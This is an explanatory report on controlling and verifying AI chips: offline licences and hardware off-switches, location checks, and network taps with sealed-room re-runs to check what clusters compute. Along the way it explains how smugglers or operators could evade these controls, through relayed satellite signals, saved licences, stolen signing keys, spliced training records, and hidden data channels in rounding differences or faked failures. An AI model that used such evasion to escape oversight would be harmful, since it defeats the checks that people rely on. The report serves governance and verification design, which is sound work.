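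Relocation locks also have no effect on machines that are already in place. StateWatch's *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov* (2025) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence identified 1,400 Western machine tools at 160 Russian weapons plants, and that 80% probably arrived before the full-scale invasion of 2022. A machine that its maker legally unlocked in Russia in 2019 would keep running after the sanctions, because the maker cannot send it a new instruction. Older machines may have no lock at all. Militarnyi's *Moscow Acquires Used CNC Machines from China for Arms Production* shows a second-hand Tsugami machine from 2001 that a Chinese supplier sold.

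Locks also cause trouble for lawful owners. Techdirt's *Latest Twist On DRM Of Physical Products* describes a machinist who owned a Mori Seiki mill outright and discovered that its GPS and gyroscope would shut it down if he moved it. Only the manufacturer could supply the unlock code. The successor company, DMG Mori (2024), said it was installing more relocation locks but could not rule out illegal deliveries to Russia by third parties.

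### Speed and altitude limits in satellite receivers

A satellite navigation receiver can guide a missile, so export rules limit the performance of receivers sold abroad. Raveon's *COCOM GPS Tracking Limits* describes how one Trimble receiver complies. If the receiver calculates that it is moving faster than 1,000 knots (about 510 metres per second) or is above 18,000 metres, it stops providing positions and keeps resetting until it is back within the limits. The international missile-technology rules now apply to airborne receivers that can work at more than 600 metres per second, according to a presentation from the Office of Space Commerce (2022).

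These receivers enforce a rule by themselves, as a listening chip would. But a missile builder needs the true position and speed, so feeding the receiver false signals to keep it below the limit would spoil the missile's guidance. An AI chip computes equally well whatever position it calculates, so its owner could feed it false signals without losing performance.

The usual way around the limit is to get a receiver that does not have one. Green (1996), in *Export laws don't just affect crypto*, quoted a manufacturer's data sheet that offered speeds of up to 25,000 nautical miles per hour as an option within the United States. That is about 25 times the export limit, which suggests that the manufacturer could choose the limit for each customer. Today, anyone can run an open-source receiver on an ordinary computer and delete any limit from its code. The export limits therefore hinder a buyer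 of finished receivers more than a government with its own engineers. AI chips differ because very few companies can make an unrestricted substitute.

The limits can stop harmless uses. A research balloon that rises slowly past 18,000 metres would lose its position even though it is nothing like a missile. Officials have had to adjust the rules as civilian uses spread. Inside GNSS's *U.S. Eases Export Regulations for GPS Receivers* describes one such change, which moved many high-speed and space receivers to a less strict export regime.

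### Using location as a password or a key

In the 1990s, the computer scientist Dorothy Denning and the engineer Peter MacDoran proposed using a person's location to control access to computers. Denning and MacDoran (1996), in *Location Based Authentication*, warned that ordinary navigation receivers were too easy to spoof. Their alternative, CyberLocator, would send raw satellite measurements from the user's site to a host computer, which would compare them with its own. They called these measurements a location signature and considered it "virtually impossible to forge", as quoted by McCullagh (2001) in *Dorothy Denning on "geo-encryption"*. One reason was that satellite orbits vary slightly and unpredictably. The other was that the US military deliberately added random errors to civilian GPS. The military stopped doing this in May 2000.

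Trei (1996), in *GPS-based authentication*, replied that an eavesdropper could use the measurements to prepare later spoofing attacks or to aim weapons at the site. If the user encrypted the link to prevent this, digital signatures could authenticate the user without satellites. Trei also noted that the antenna would have to be near the computer, not on the roof, and that GPS works badly inside steel-framed buildings. CyberLocator also needs an outbound message, which is a further disadvantage for an air-gapped site.

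Geo-encryption, a later proposal, needs only an inbound channel. Scott and Denning's *Geo-Encryption* (2003) described using GPS to protect encrypted data. The sender converts the intended location into a number, the "geolock", and combines it with the decryption key. The receiver measures its position, calculates the geolock and uses it to recover the key. A receiver anywhere else would calculate a different number and get the wrong key. *Location Based Encryption & Its Role In Digital Cinema Distribution* (2003) applied the idea to films, and Qiu, Lo and colleagues' *Geoencryption using Loran* (2007) examined it with Loran, a ground-based radio navigation system.

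However, a location is easy to guess. If the geolock identifies a square 100 metres wide, the Earth's surface contains about 51 billion such squares, so the geolock adds at most 36 bits of security. A computer that tested a million squares per second would try them all in 14 hours. The attacker usually knows which building the sender has in mind and would not need to search them all. The protection therefore depends on the owner being unable to open the device or spoof the receiver.

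The cryptographer Bruce Schneier made this objection in CIO Insight's *How Geo-Encryption Makes Copyright Protection Global*. Denning, who had helped found the company GeoCodex to develop such devices, agreed that nobody would ever solve the problem completely, but believed the devices would still make an attacker's job much harder. In *Location-Based Quantum Encryption*, Schneier (2010) later dismissed ordinary location-based encryption as a failure because an attacker can fake the location.

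### Which designs failed closed

Owners could safely block any message whose only effect was to stop their equipment. DirecTV's search program had no effect on a read-only card, and a revocation list would have no effect on a chip whose owner never loaded it. Blocking did not work against messages the equipment needed to keep working, such as a new service key, the 63 updates or the password for a relocated lathe. A chip designer who expects a hostile owner should therefore make permission expire by default rather than rely on a shutdown order.

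Failing closed did not stop owners who had extracted the secrets, because a computer imitating a DirecTV card could accept every update and ignore the final command. DirecTV introduced one card in late 1996, and by January 2001 pirates had been using it to unlock channels for four years, so its protection had apparently lasted only a few months. DirecTV could respond by mailing customers new cards. The lock on an AI chip is part of a processor worth tens of thousands of dollars, so it would have to withstand attack for the chip's whole working life, unless the maker put it in a separate module that an inspector could replace.

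A system that fails closed can stop honest owners from using their equipment. A television viewer whose card stops working misses a programme, and a machinist can't use a mill until the code arrives. If 10,000 AI chips each earned $2 an hour, a missing permission would cost their operator $480,000 a day.

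## Designs for licensing AI chips by one-way message

With an offline licence, a regulator would sign a permission to compute, and the AI chip would stop or slow down when the permission ran out, much as a television receiver loses its picture without a new service key. Somebody could carry the licence in on a disk or send it through a data diode. The published designs differ in how hard the licensing would be to bypass and in whether the chip must also send something out.

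### A licence that needs only new firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a lock that a manufacturer could add to chips it had already sold, because it needs only an update to the firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages a chip. Each licence is a small file with three fields: the number of the chip it is for, a licence number that rises with each new licence, and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second.

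The regulator signs the file, and the chip uses it as follows:

1. When the chip starts, it looks for a licence in its memory.
2. It checks that the chip number is its own, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, and that the signature fits the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
3. It permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter.
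4. It subtracts from the meter as it works. At zero, it halts and looks for another licence.

The chip number stops an owner from using one licence on more than one chip, and the licence number stops them from using it twice.

An owner might instead try to replace the firmware. Many chips already have secure boot, which runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. But the manufacturer also signed the old firmware, which had no lock. The chip therefore needs rollback protection, a stored minimum version number that can only increase. If the manufacturer released a version with a flaw in the lock, owners could keep using it on any chip whose minimum they had not raised.

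The record of used licences needs similar protection. If the chip kept it in ordinary memory, the owner could copy the memory, use a licence, then restore the copy and use the licence again. Signing the record would not help, because the old copy has a valid signature too. Petrie suggests tiny fuses that a chip can burn but never restore. A chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If it has 100 and burns one for each licence, a five-year working life requires licences that last at least 18 days. But in this design the chip loses its remaining allowance whenever it loses power, so a power cut on the first day of an 18-day licence would waste the other 17.

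The design suits an air-gapped site fairly well. The owner can email the regulator a list of chip numbers from another computer, and the regulator can issue licences without receiving any messages from the chips. Petrie also describes a version for chips without secure memory, in which the chip generates a random request each time it starts and the regulator signs it, so this version needs an outbound message at every restart.

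Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months to develop and that a more robust version would take six months. NVIDIA's product documents indicate that the H100 already has secure boot and rollback protection, but Petrie could not tell how much free secure memory it has.

### Counting work or counting time

A licence that limits how much work a chip can do does not need a trustworthy clock. If the owner slows the chip's clock, the allowance lasts longer but the chip does less work each second, so the owner gains nothing. The owner could still tamper with the counter that tracks the allowance. Petrie's design compares several counters and cancels the remaining allowance if they disagree.

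The main weakness of a work limit is that owners can save up unused licences. If a regulator issues enough licences for a chip to run all the time, but the owner uses it only 60% of the time, the owner saves almost five months of full-time computing in a year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes licences as a "pause button" for dangerous AI development, and saved licences would delay the pause. Petrie suggests making owners prove that they have used their old licences before they get new ones, but the proof is a signed message from the chip, which an air-gapped operator may refuse to release.

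A licence with an expiry date cannot be saved for use after that date, but to enforce it the chip needs a protected clock with its own battery. The clock does not have to be very accurate. An ordinary crystal with an error of one part per million drifts by about half a minute in a year, which hardly matters for a month-long licence. An owner who slowed the clock by 10% would get only 33 days from a 30-day licence.

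A licence could include both an expiry date and a work limit. The expiry date would prevent the owner from saving unused work allowance for later, and the work limit would still apply if the owner managed to stop the clock.

### Locks built into the hardware

Firmware locks are vulnerable to physical attack. An attacker who disturbs the chip's voltage at the right moment may make it skip the signature check. Researchers have therefore proposed several kinds of dedicated hardware.

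*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research organisation in Washington, proposes a security module on every data-centre AI chip that would block the chip unless its firmware and licence were up to date. CNAS would start with firmware locks on chips going to places with a high risk of smuggling, then make chips show signs of tampering, and finally make them resist it. It estimates that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware. It could take another four years for enough of the new chips to enter use, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

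Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, could enforce detailed rules, such as a limit on the computing used to train one model, as well as switch a chip on and off. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a sealed enclosure that contains the AI chip and a "guarantee processor". All the chip's data would pass through the guarantee processor, which would enforce the rules. Opening the enclosure would erase its keys and could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The earlier *flex HEGs memo* (2024) sets the standard that nobody should be able to bypass the check without making the device permanently useless.

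FlexHEGs could receive their licences by one-way message. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that licences and updates can arrive by any channel, and suggests data diodes for sites that need frequent renewals. Each licence would state the oldest version of the rules that the chip may use, so that an operator could not accept new licences while refusing new rules.

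The enclosure is the hardest part to judge. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four cryptographic devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for such devices. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although an older IBM device had been broken. An enclosure for an AI chip would also have to let out much more heat and allow repairs.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes spreading the lock across the chip. Thousands of small "security blocks" would each control an essential operation, such as directing data left or right, and would block that operation unless the chip had a valid licence. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

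In the main version, each block generates a random nonce that the licence must match. The nonces total about 10 kB per chip, and Petrie recognises that this may worry air-gapped sites. Random numbers of that length could hide more than 300 encryption keys of 256 bits.

A variant without random numbers would suit a receive-only chip better. Each block makes its nonce by combining its own fixed number with a counter that rises with every licence. Petrie proposes this to guard against a faulty random number generator, but it would also let a regulator who knew the block numbers calculate every future nonce and issue licences without hearing from the chip. Daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 bits of write-once memory in each block. Restarts would still be a problem because the blocks lose their allowance when the power goes off. The operator would therefore need spare licences,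 which a smuggler could save.

### What engineers have built

The evidence for these locks is mostly theoretical. In April 2026, Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms for controlling AI hardware and classified hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning they are plausible but have no working prototype. The figures for transistors and development time are estimates.

Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use in detail. This could help identify what the chip is doing, but that is a different task from enforcing a licence. The closest commercial product to a chip licensing system is Intel On Demand, which makes customers buy licences to unlock certain features of Intel chips. It shows that companies can sell and manage chip licences, but its customers have much less reason to attack the lock than the owner of a smuggled AI cluster would.

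Existing chips also have counters for their arithmetic and data transfers, which a regulator could adapt cheaply. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a hostile owner, because the counters are meant for finding faults and the owner can access them through the firmware.

### A complete receive-only protocol

The following protocol is an illustration that combines the published parts. It is not a design that anybody has built.

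At the factory, the manufacturer gives each chip a permanent number, the public key of an issuer (the authority that will sign permissions), a satellite receiver, and an atomic clock with its own battery. The manufacturer sets the clock through a trusted two-way exchange. The system then works like this:

1. Each week, the issuer signs one policy for all chips. It contains a policy number, the oldest permitted firmware version, the permitted countries, a list of revoked chips and an expiry date 30 days away.
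2. The policy reaches the chip by satellite, through a data diode or on a disk.
3. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the policy is newer than the last one, and looks for its own number on the list.
4. The chip checks its position from authenticated satellite signals and compares satellite time with its own clock. It must pass this test at least once a week.
5. If the chip fails a test or its policy expires, it saves its work and stops.

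In a normal month, policy 41 arrives on 1 March and lasts until 31 March. Policy 42 arrives on 8 March and lasts until 7 April. A storm blocks reception on 15 March, so policy 43 never arrives, but policy 42 still has 23 days left. The chip therefore keeps running without interruption, and policy 44 arrives on 22 March. No data has left the building, so the issuer knows only which policies it sent.

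Suppose a smuggler takes the chip to a forbidden country on 10 March. If the smuggler connects an ordinary antenna, the chip detects that it is in the wrong place and stops. With no antenna, it stops within a week. The smuggler's best option is to relay signals from an antenna in the approved hall. The position then looks right, and the chip can detect the relay only if its clock is accurate enough to reveal the delay.

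If the relay works, the chip receives each new policy and keeps running. The issuer can add the chip to the revoked list only after learning from another source that it is missing. The smuggler can then withhold the new list, but the last policy that doesn't list the chip's number as revoked expires within 30 days. With inspections every six months, the smuggler could therefore use the chip for up to seven months.

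If a jammer blocks the satellites instead, an honest data centre operator can bring in new policies on a disk. But a disk cannot replace the position check, so the chip stops after a week without satellite signals.

A stolen signing key is the worst case. The thief could sign a policy that never expired and revoked no chips, which would let smuggled chips run indefinitely. The issuer could send honest owners a replacement key, but smugglers would not install it. The thief could also sign a policy that revoked every chip, or one with the highest possible number, which would make chips reject all later genuine policies.

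The chip could reduce the damage by rejecting any policy that lasted longer than 30 days. It could also compare issue dates instead of policy numbers and reject any date in the future. A thief with access to the signing machine for one afternoon could still sign a year's worth of policies, each with a later date. To prevent this, every policy could include the latest authentication key that Galileo had released. The chip could check that the key matched the policy's date, and the thief could not know future keys. These checks would not stop a thief who kept a copy of the signing key.

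### A separate licence for every chip

A single policy for all chips is short, but it renews permission for every chip it does not list. A shell company that imported chips and disappeared would keep its permission until somebody noticed. With a separate licence for each chip, the issuer could require owners to apply for every renewal, so a company that had disappeared would have to contact the issuer again and lie to renew its licences.

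A 100-byte licence is long enough. An ordinary signature takes 64 bytes, which leaves 36 for the chip number, licence number, allowance, expiry date and firmware version. For a million chips, the total is

1,000,000 × 100 bytes = 100 million bytes, or 800 million bits

Galileo gives each satellite 20 bits per second for authentication. At that rate, one satellite would take 463 days to send 100 megabytes of licences, so monthly licences would be impossible. A satellite data broadcast at 50 million bits per second would take 16 seconds. An operator with 10,000 chips would need only one megabyte, which anybody could carry in on a disk.

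Petrie and Aarne recommend signatures that can withstand quantum computers, which would make the message longer. The shortest signature in ML-DSA, the main US standard for such signatures, is 2,420 bytes. A million licences would then take about 2.5 billion bytes, or under seven minutes of the same broadcast. The volume of data is therefore a problem for navigation satellites but not for other delivery routes.

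### When the messages stop

If a chip has received no new permission for a month, the owner may be blocking a revocation, a jammer may be drowning out the broadcast, or the issuer may have stopped signing. The chip has the same information in each case, so it has to respond in the same way.

Nobody can remotely shut down a chip against its owner's wishes if it keeps running after its licence expires, which is why Petrie and colleagues call expiry the only reliable remote off-switch. But making the chip stop at expiry lets a jammer shut down an honest data centre by blocking renewals, and lets the issuer do the same by not renewing.

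Longer licences are harder to disrupt by jamming, but they let a revoked chip run for longer. With 30-day licences, a revoked chip may run for another 30 days, and a jammer may have to block every delivery route for weeks to do any harm. Petrie's paper on embedded off-switches suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as an emergency route. Petrie and Aarne give the example of three-month licences, which would let an owner ignore a new rule for three months. A site with a data diode could manage with short licences, because renewal would be automatic, but a site that relied on couriers would need longer ones.

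A chip could also slow down instead of stopping. Ansari describes a scheme from RAND in which a chip without a licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. This would let an honest operator finish small jobs and diagnose the problem. A smuggler with 100,000 chips would have the equivalent of 1,000 at full speed.

Petrie and colleagues propose a more selective fallback called a baseline ruleset, a set of uses that no issuer can take away. It might always allow small clusters, or programs that authorities had approved as safe. This would protect honest owners better than a blanket slowdown. But nobody could force an owner to update the baseline, so a mistake in it would be permanent. If an approved AI model later turned out to be dangerous, unlicensed chips could go on running it.

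### A receive-only terminal that protects its user

*Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) describes an AI terminal for places such as hospitals. The terminal runs its model locally and receives signed, encrypted data by satellite. The paper argues formally that an attacker limited to computer networks cannot reach it.

Their main proof represents networked devices as points joined by lines, along which an attack spreads. The terminal has no network connection, so it is not one of the points, and no path can lead to it. A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, therefore cannot reach the terminal through the network, and neither can an attacker who has broken into the hospital's other computers.

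This result follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is useful because it holds however badly the hospital protects its network. Srinivasan and Vasu explicitly assume that the hardware behaves as specified, that the terminal checks every signature before it processes a message, and that the building is physically secure. The proof does not cover bugs in the terminal's software, theft of the broadcaster's signing key, or physical attackers, which they define to include anyone with a radio transmitter.

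They go too far in saying that the argument also holds for a terminal on an ordinary network if software reliably blocks all outgoing traffic. Such a terminal still has a network connection and receives packets, so it is one of the points and the proof does not apply.

The bigger limitation for licensing AI chips is that the paper's terminal protects its user. The owner of a smuggled chip is an attacker with unlimited physical access, and the proof excludes such attackers. The paper therefore supports the claim that a receive-only chip can be safe from remote attackers, but not that it can control how its owner uses it.

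The terminal outputs its results as an optical code, which the patient scans with a phone. The phone notifies the operator's servers when each session starts and ends, and the operator uses these reports to notice broken terminals. An air-gapped data centre would not allow this, because the phone is connected to the internet.

Srinivasan and Vasu acknowledge that revocation is slow without a return channel. The terminal cannot send a query to check whether its permission is still valid, so the operator has to wait for the next broadcast and gets no confirmation that it arrived. For a cooperative user, the delay depends on how often broadcasts occur.

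A prototype combining a receive-only satellite terminal with a compressed model of about two billion parameters shows that the parts can work together. It was meant to complete each session in under three seconds, but measurements of its speed and reliability were left to future work.

### Kill switches, stolen keys and abusive issuers

NVIDIA's objection to kill switches applies to all these locks. CNAS replies that licences need neither secret monitoring nor back doors, because the mechanism can be public and the owner can know exactly when a licence will expire. That addresses the objection to secrecy, but whoever issues the licences would still have the power to disable chips. Petrie and colleagues accept that a chip that needs a licence for all its work effectively has a remote off-switch. The US Chip Security Act would forbid the government from requiring kill switches, and an opponent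 could argue that an expiring licence is one.

Key extraction is less of a danger here than for location pings. A chip that only checks signatures stores the issuer's public key, which is not secret, so an attacker has to alter the chip instead of reading it. Petrie's embedded blocks have the public key wired into the circuit, where the owner cannot easily replace it. Most tools for editing circuits are also too coarse for the newest chips. But the issuer cannot replace a wired-in key either, so theft of the matching private key would affect those chips for as long as they are in use. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage.

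Losing the signing key would be as serious as having it stolen. If an attacker destroyed every copy, nobody could renew any licence, and all the chips would eventually stop working. Backups in several places would prevent this, but each backup gives a thief another target.

The usual reply to fears of an abusive issuer is to divide the signing power. Petrie and Aarne give a procedure in which a chip accepts an update only if at least k of n authorities have signed it, and the same rule could apply to licences. A thief would then need k keys. A group of authorities could block a renewal if it left fewer than k willing to sign, which takes n − k + 1 of them. With five authorities:

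| Signatures required | Keys a thief must steal | Authorities needed to block a renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

If all five governments must sign each license, forgery is very difficult, but any one government can shut down every chip by refusing to sign. If one signature is enough, no government can shut chips down alone, but any of them can license its own chips without the others' agreement. Requiring three signatures avoids both extremes, although it does not help a country that expects three of the five to act together against it.

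A related idea, which Ansari rates as speculative, would require several parties to approve each large training run. Nobody has built a prototype, and it is unclear who would choose the signatories or what should happen if one failed to respond. If licences expire, a signatory that responds slowly could do as much harm as a hostile one.

The choice between a shared policy and separate licences also affects how easily an issuer could abuse its power. A public list of revoked chips lets everyone see which chips the issuer has cut off. With separate licences, the issuer can quietly let one company's licence lapse, and the company has no simple way to prove it. Petrie and colleagues point out that anyone holding a licence can show it to prove that the issuer signed it, but it is much harder to prove that no licence exists.

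## Designs for checking what a cluster computes

A licence controls whether a chip may run, but it gives the verifier no evidence of what the chip computes. A treaty partner who suspects that a cluster is running an undeclared AI model would need a record of the cluster's work, but that record contains the customer data and model weights that the operator most wants to protect. Recent designs are meant to meet both needs in four stages. Network taps copy the cluster's traffic, a short code fixes the record so that the operator cannot change it later, computers in a sealed room re-run a random sample of the work, and only a verdict leaves the room.

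Two of the main designs appeared in July 2025. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes six layers of checks, including network taps. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes doing the checking in a data centre on neutral territory. In April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues specified a gateway that records everything entering and leaving a data centre. MIRI's system overview includes a similar gateway in a complete system. Miles Brundage is an author of both 2025 reports, and Naci Cankaya led the gateway paper and wrote the overview, so the agreement between these designs is weaker evidence than it would be if the teams were independent.

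### How a hash fixes the record

The short code is a hash, the output of a one-way function like the one that links Galileo's keys. In the gateway design it is 256 bits long, however much data goes in, and nobody can feasibly find other data with the same hash. The verifier can therefore hold the hash without seeing the data, and later use it to confirm that the data the operator produces is the original.

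A hash protects long messages better than short ones, because short ones are easier to guess. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could test about 5 × 10²⁰ guesses in a month. If about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) are plausible at each point in a sentence, that is enough to try every plausible sequence of six. A verifier who received a separate hash for every token could therefore work out customers' answers. Calculating each hash over more traffic, such as 100 packets, prevents this.

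### One request, from the user to the verdict

Suppose a user asks an AI model to summarise a contract, and the reply is 400 tokens long. Many services send each token as soon as it is ready, wrapped in about 200 bytes of formatting, so the reply takes up 400 packets and about 80,000 bytes. In MIRI's design, the check would work like this:

1. The request reaches a group of AI chips through a cable with a tap on it, and the reply leaves through the same cable.
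2. The tap collects packets into groups and calculates a hash of each group. With 100 packets in a group, this reply alone would produce four hashes, or 128 bytes. In practice other users' packets share the cable, so the reply's packets fall into many different groups.
3. The hashes leave the tap by optical fibre. A splitter, which can be as simple as two fibres fused together, gives the operator a copy. The operator calculates the same hashes from its own record of the traffic and confirms that the tap sent nothing else.
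4. The operator's equipment re-sends the hashes at times that the tap cannot control, which removes any message hidden in their timing. A second splitter lets the verifier's equipment confirm that the operator has not altered them.
5. The operator stores the traffic with a list of what each part of it was.
6. Later, perhaps months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends that choice into the sealed room through a data diode.
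7. The operator gives the room the matching traffic, the model and the settings. The room contains three computers: one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each hashes the traffic and compares the result with the stored hash.
8. Each computer runs the model again on the user's request, compares the new reply with the recorded one, and checks that the rules allowed both the model and the use.
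9. If all three agree, the verdict leaves the room. If they disagree, nothing leaves and the two sides investigate.

If an operator who had used a forbidden model handed over invented traffic, the hash would not match. If it handed over the real traffic but claimed that an approved model had written it, the re-run would produce a different reply. Refusing to hand over the traffic counts as failing the check. The operator would escape detection only if the verifier never picked the forbidden model's reply, or if that reply never crossed the cable.

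The third computer and the comparison are there because neither side can inspect a modern chip well enough to trust it. But only a modern AI chip can re-run a large model quickly. MIRI would therefore have each side build a small, simple computer to direct a fast AI chip that nobody trusts. The simple computer sends the fast chip the user's request, withholds the recorded result, and compares the chip's output with that result. Without the recorded result, a rigged chip can pass only by doing the calculation correctly.

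### How many records to check

The formula for inspectors who take apart randomly chosen racks also applies to records. If 1% of records are false, a 95% chance of finding at least one requires n checks, where:

1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95
n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.99 = 298.1

The verifier must therefore check 299 records. As a rule of thumb, the number needed is three divided by the false fraction.

| Share of records that are false | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
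|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The formula does not include the total number of records, so 299 checks are as good for a giant cluster as for a small one. The checks also take little computing time. If each record were a reply of 1,000 tokens, one GPU working at the 2,000 tokens per second that Cankaya and colleagues assume could regenerate all 299 in two and a half minutes. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed put the overhead of imitating the operator's chips in software on different hardware at about 10,000 times, which would raise the time for one GPU to 17 days.

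Sampling is much less effective at catching rare violations. MIRI assumes that a fleet of 200,000 GPUs answers about 17 billion requests a day. If 1,000 of those answers broke the rules, the verifier would need about 51 million checks a day for a 95% chance of finding one. Sampling is therefore better suited to enforcing a ban on running an undeclared model for millions of users than a ban on producing a single dangerous answer.

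The formula also assumes that the check is never wrong. If it caught only half of the false records, the verifier would need 598 checks instead of 299. False alarms are a bigger political problem. If one honest record in 1,000 failed because of a technical fault, a daily sample of 299 would contain at least one failure on 26% of days, and the verifier would have grounds to accuse an innocent operator about twice a week. MIRI recognises that a verifier cannot tell from a mismatch whether cheating, faulty software or a cosmic ray caused it. It calls for a procedure that always ends in a finding of error or malice, but leaves its design to others.

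Checking training requires further tests. Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and a verifier can re-run the stretch between two neighbouring checkpoints. Baker and colleagues describe a "glueing" attack, in which the operator joins records from two different training runs and presents them as one. Every stretch except the join is genuine, so if the record has 10,000 stretches, 299 random checks have only a 3% chance of including the join. To counter this, the verifier can run a test that takes little compute on every stretch, such as looking for a sudden jump in the model's weights.

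An operator could also write training code that copies finished weights out of the "training data" instead of learning them. Requiring the operator to use a random starting point and a random data order prevents many such tricks. These defences do not work when the model generates its own data as it learns, and researchers have tested them only on a limited scale.

### Where to put the taps

The links between AI chips carry far more data than the link to the outside world. Baker and colleagues put the traffic at about a terabyte per second for a single chip and 100 gigabytes per second for a server. A tap on one server would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so it could keep only a sample of the traffic. Tapping individual chips would also require redesigning some of the industry's most advanced hardware.

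By contrast, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 100,000 GPUs serving customers at full capacity sends out only 40 gigabytes per second, less than half of what Baker and colleagues expect from one server's internal link. The estimate is deliberately high because it assumes the wasteful format of 200 bytes per token. At that rate the operator would have to store 1.26 million terabytes a year, which would fill 45,000 hard drives. The drives alone, without backups or the machines to hold them, would cost about €22.5 million, which is under 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

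Moving the tap outwards makes recording affordable, but the verifier sees less. A tap between chips captures the numbers they exchange as they calculate, while a tap on the outside link captures only what goes in and out. Cankaya and colleagues accept this and set a narrower goal. Their gateway would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the data centre, but it would not prevent the work itself.

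The gateway must also remove details from the traffic that could carry hidden data. A computer can freely choose some details of every connection, such as a port number. Choosing between two port numbers on 1,000 connections per second would leak about 10 megabytes a day. The gateway replaces these details with random numbers that the two sides choose together, using commitments as in Desmedt's signature method.

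MIRI would put a tap on each group of a few hundred chips, enough to run a large model. Training can spread one model over a whole cluster, so the tapped boundary would have to enclose the entire cluster, or the verifier would have to sample the much faster internal links.

The designs also differ in what the two sides must trust together, and only some of them come with cost figures.

| Design | Source of evidence | What both sides must trust | Cost | Time |
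|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | AI chips, taps, sensors and staff | Monitoring devices that both sides have vetted | No total | No date, though checks based on staff could start first |
| Harack and colleagues | AI chips or network hardware | Hardware that both sides have inspected, and a neutral data centre | No total | Perhaps months for new devices, a few years for the system |
| Cankaya and colleagues | A gateway on the outside link | Fibre splitters and the guards around the site | €22.5 million for a year's storage | A few months for a small demonstration |
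| MIRI | Taps on groups of chips | Fibre splitters, data diodes, enclosures and guards | Target of under 10% of the hardware's cost, ideally under 1% | Target of weeks or months to deploy |

MIRI's figures are requirements that a system should meet, and they don't show that any system could meet them. The storage figure does come from a calculation, but it leaves out guards, inspectors and the sealed room.

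### When an honest re-run gives a different answer

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. An AI model does billions of such additions, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words it picks, after which every later word may differ too.

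If a verifier tolerates these differences, the operator can hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a large cluster could hide 40 million bits per second in its models' answers this way. They call this by far the largest leak that their gateway leaves open.

MIRI argues that the operator can avoid the problem by recording five things: the type of chip, the exact model weights, how the chips divided up the work, the software versions, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the number of requests changes while a service is running, and recording it takes one whole number per step. With this record, the sealed room can add the numbers in the original order, even on different hardware. Cankaya demonstrated this with an emulator for Qwen3 4B, which has about four billion parameters. The emulator is slow, and frontier models are hundreds of times larger than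 Qwen3 4B. Cankaya and colleagues also point to software that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2026, which gives identical results however many requests the chips process together, apparently with little loss of speed.

### Work that never reaches the tap

A tap monitors only the cable it is on, so the designs depend on guards, inspections and shielding to stop the operator from using a hidden cable or a physical side channel. They also need a way to detect secret work whose result is small enough to leak out. The operator could leak such a result by faking failures. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 200,000 GPUs suffer about 96 unexpected failures a day. If the operator chose the exact word at which each reply broke off, the failures could carry about 1,000 bits a day, enough for four encryption keys.

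One way to look for secret work is to compare the computing that the operator declares with the computing that its chips could have done. Baker and colleagues give several methods, and the simplest divides the declared operations by the number that an efficiently used chip performs in an hour. Suppose 10,000 chips run for a day, which is 240,000 chip-hours. Each could in theory do 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and the verifier assumes that a good operator achieves half of that. If the declared work comes to 3.24 × 10²³ operations, then

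3.24 × 10²³ / (3.6 × 10¹⁸ × 0.5) = 180,000 chip-hours

That leaves 60,000 chip-hours, or a quarter of the day's capacity, unexplained. But if the operator's engineers achieved only 40% efficiency, the same work would have taken 225,000 chip-hours, leaving only 15,000 unexplained. Real efficiency ranges from below 1% to about 90%, so this method can expose only large amounts of secret work. Power meters and other sensors could narrow the range.

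A second method is to fill the chips' memory with random data and then request pieces of it at unpredictable times. If a secret model occupied the memory, the operator would have to fetch the data from another server. MIRI estimates that this would take one or two microseconds, compared with about a tenth of a microsecond from local memory. It knows of no experiment that has measured the difference from outside the server.

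None of this helps with a cluster that the operator never declared. To find those, Baker and colleagues propose tracking chips from the factory onwards and relying on people. Three of their six layers are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. To protect whistleblowers, they suggest that all relevant employees regularly visit an office that the verifier controls, so that the employer cannot tell who reported something. A secret project would need many people to keep quiet. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, for example, although the number needed could fall as AI takes over more of the work.

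### What still leaves the building

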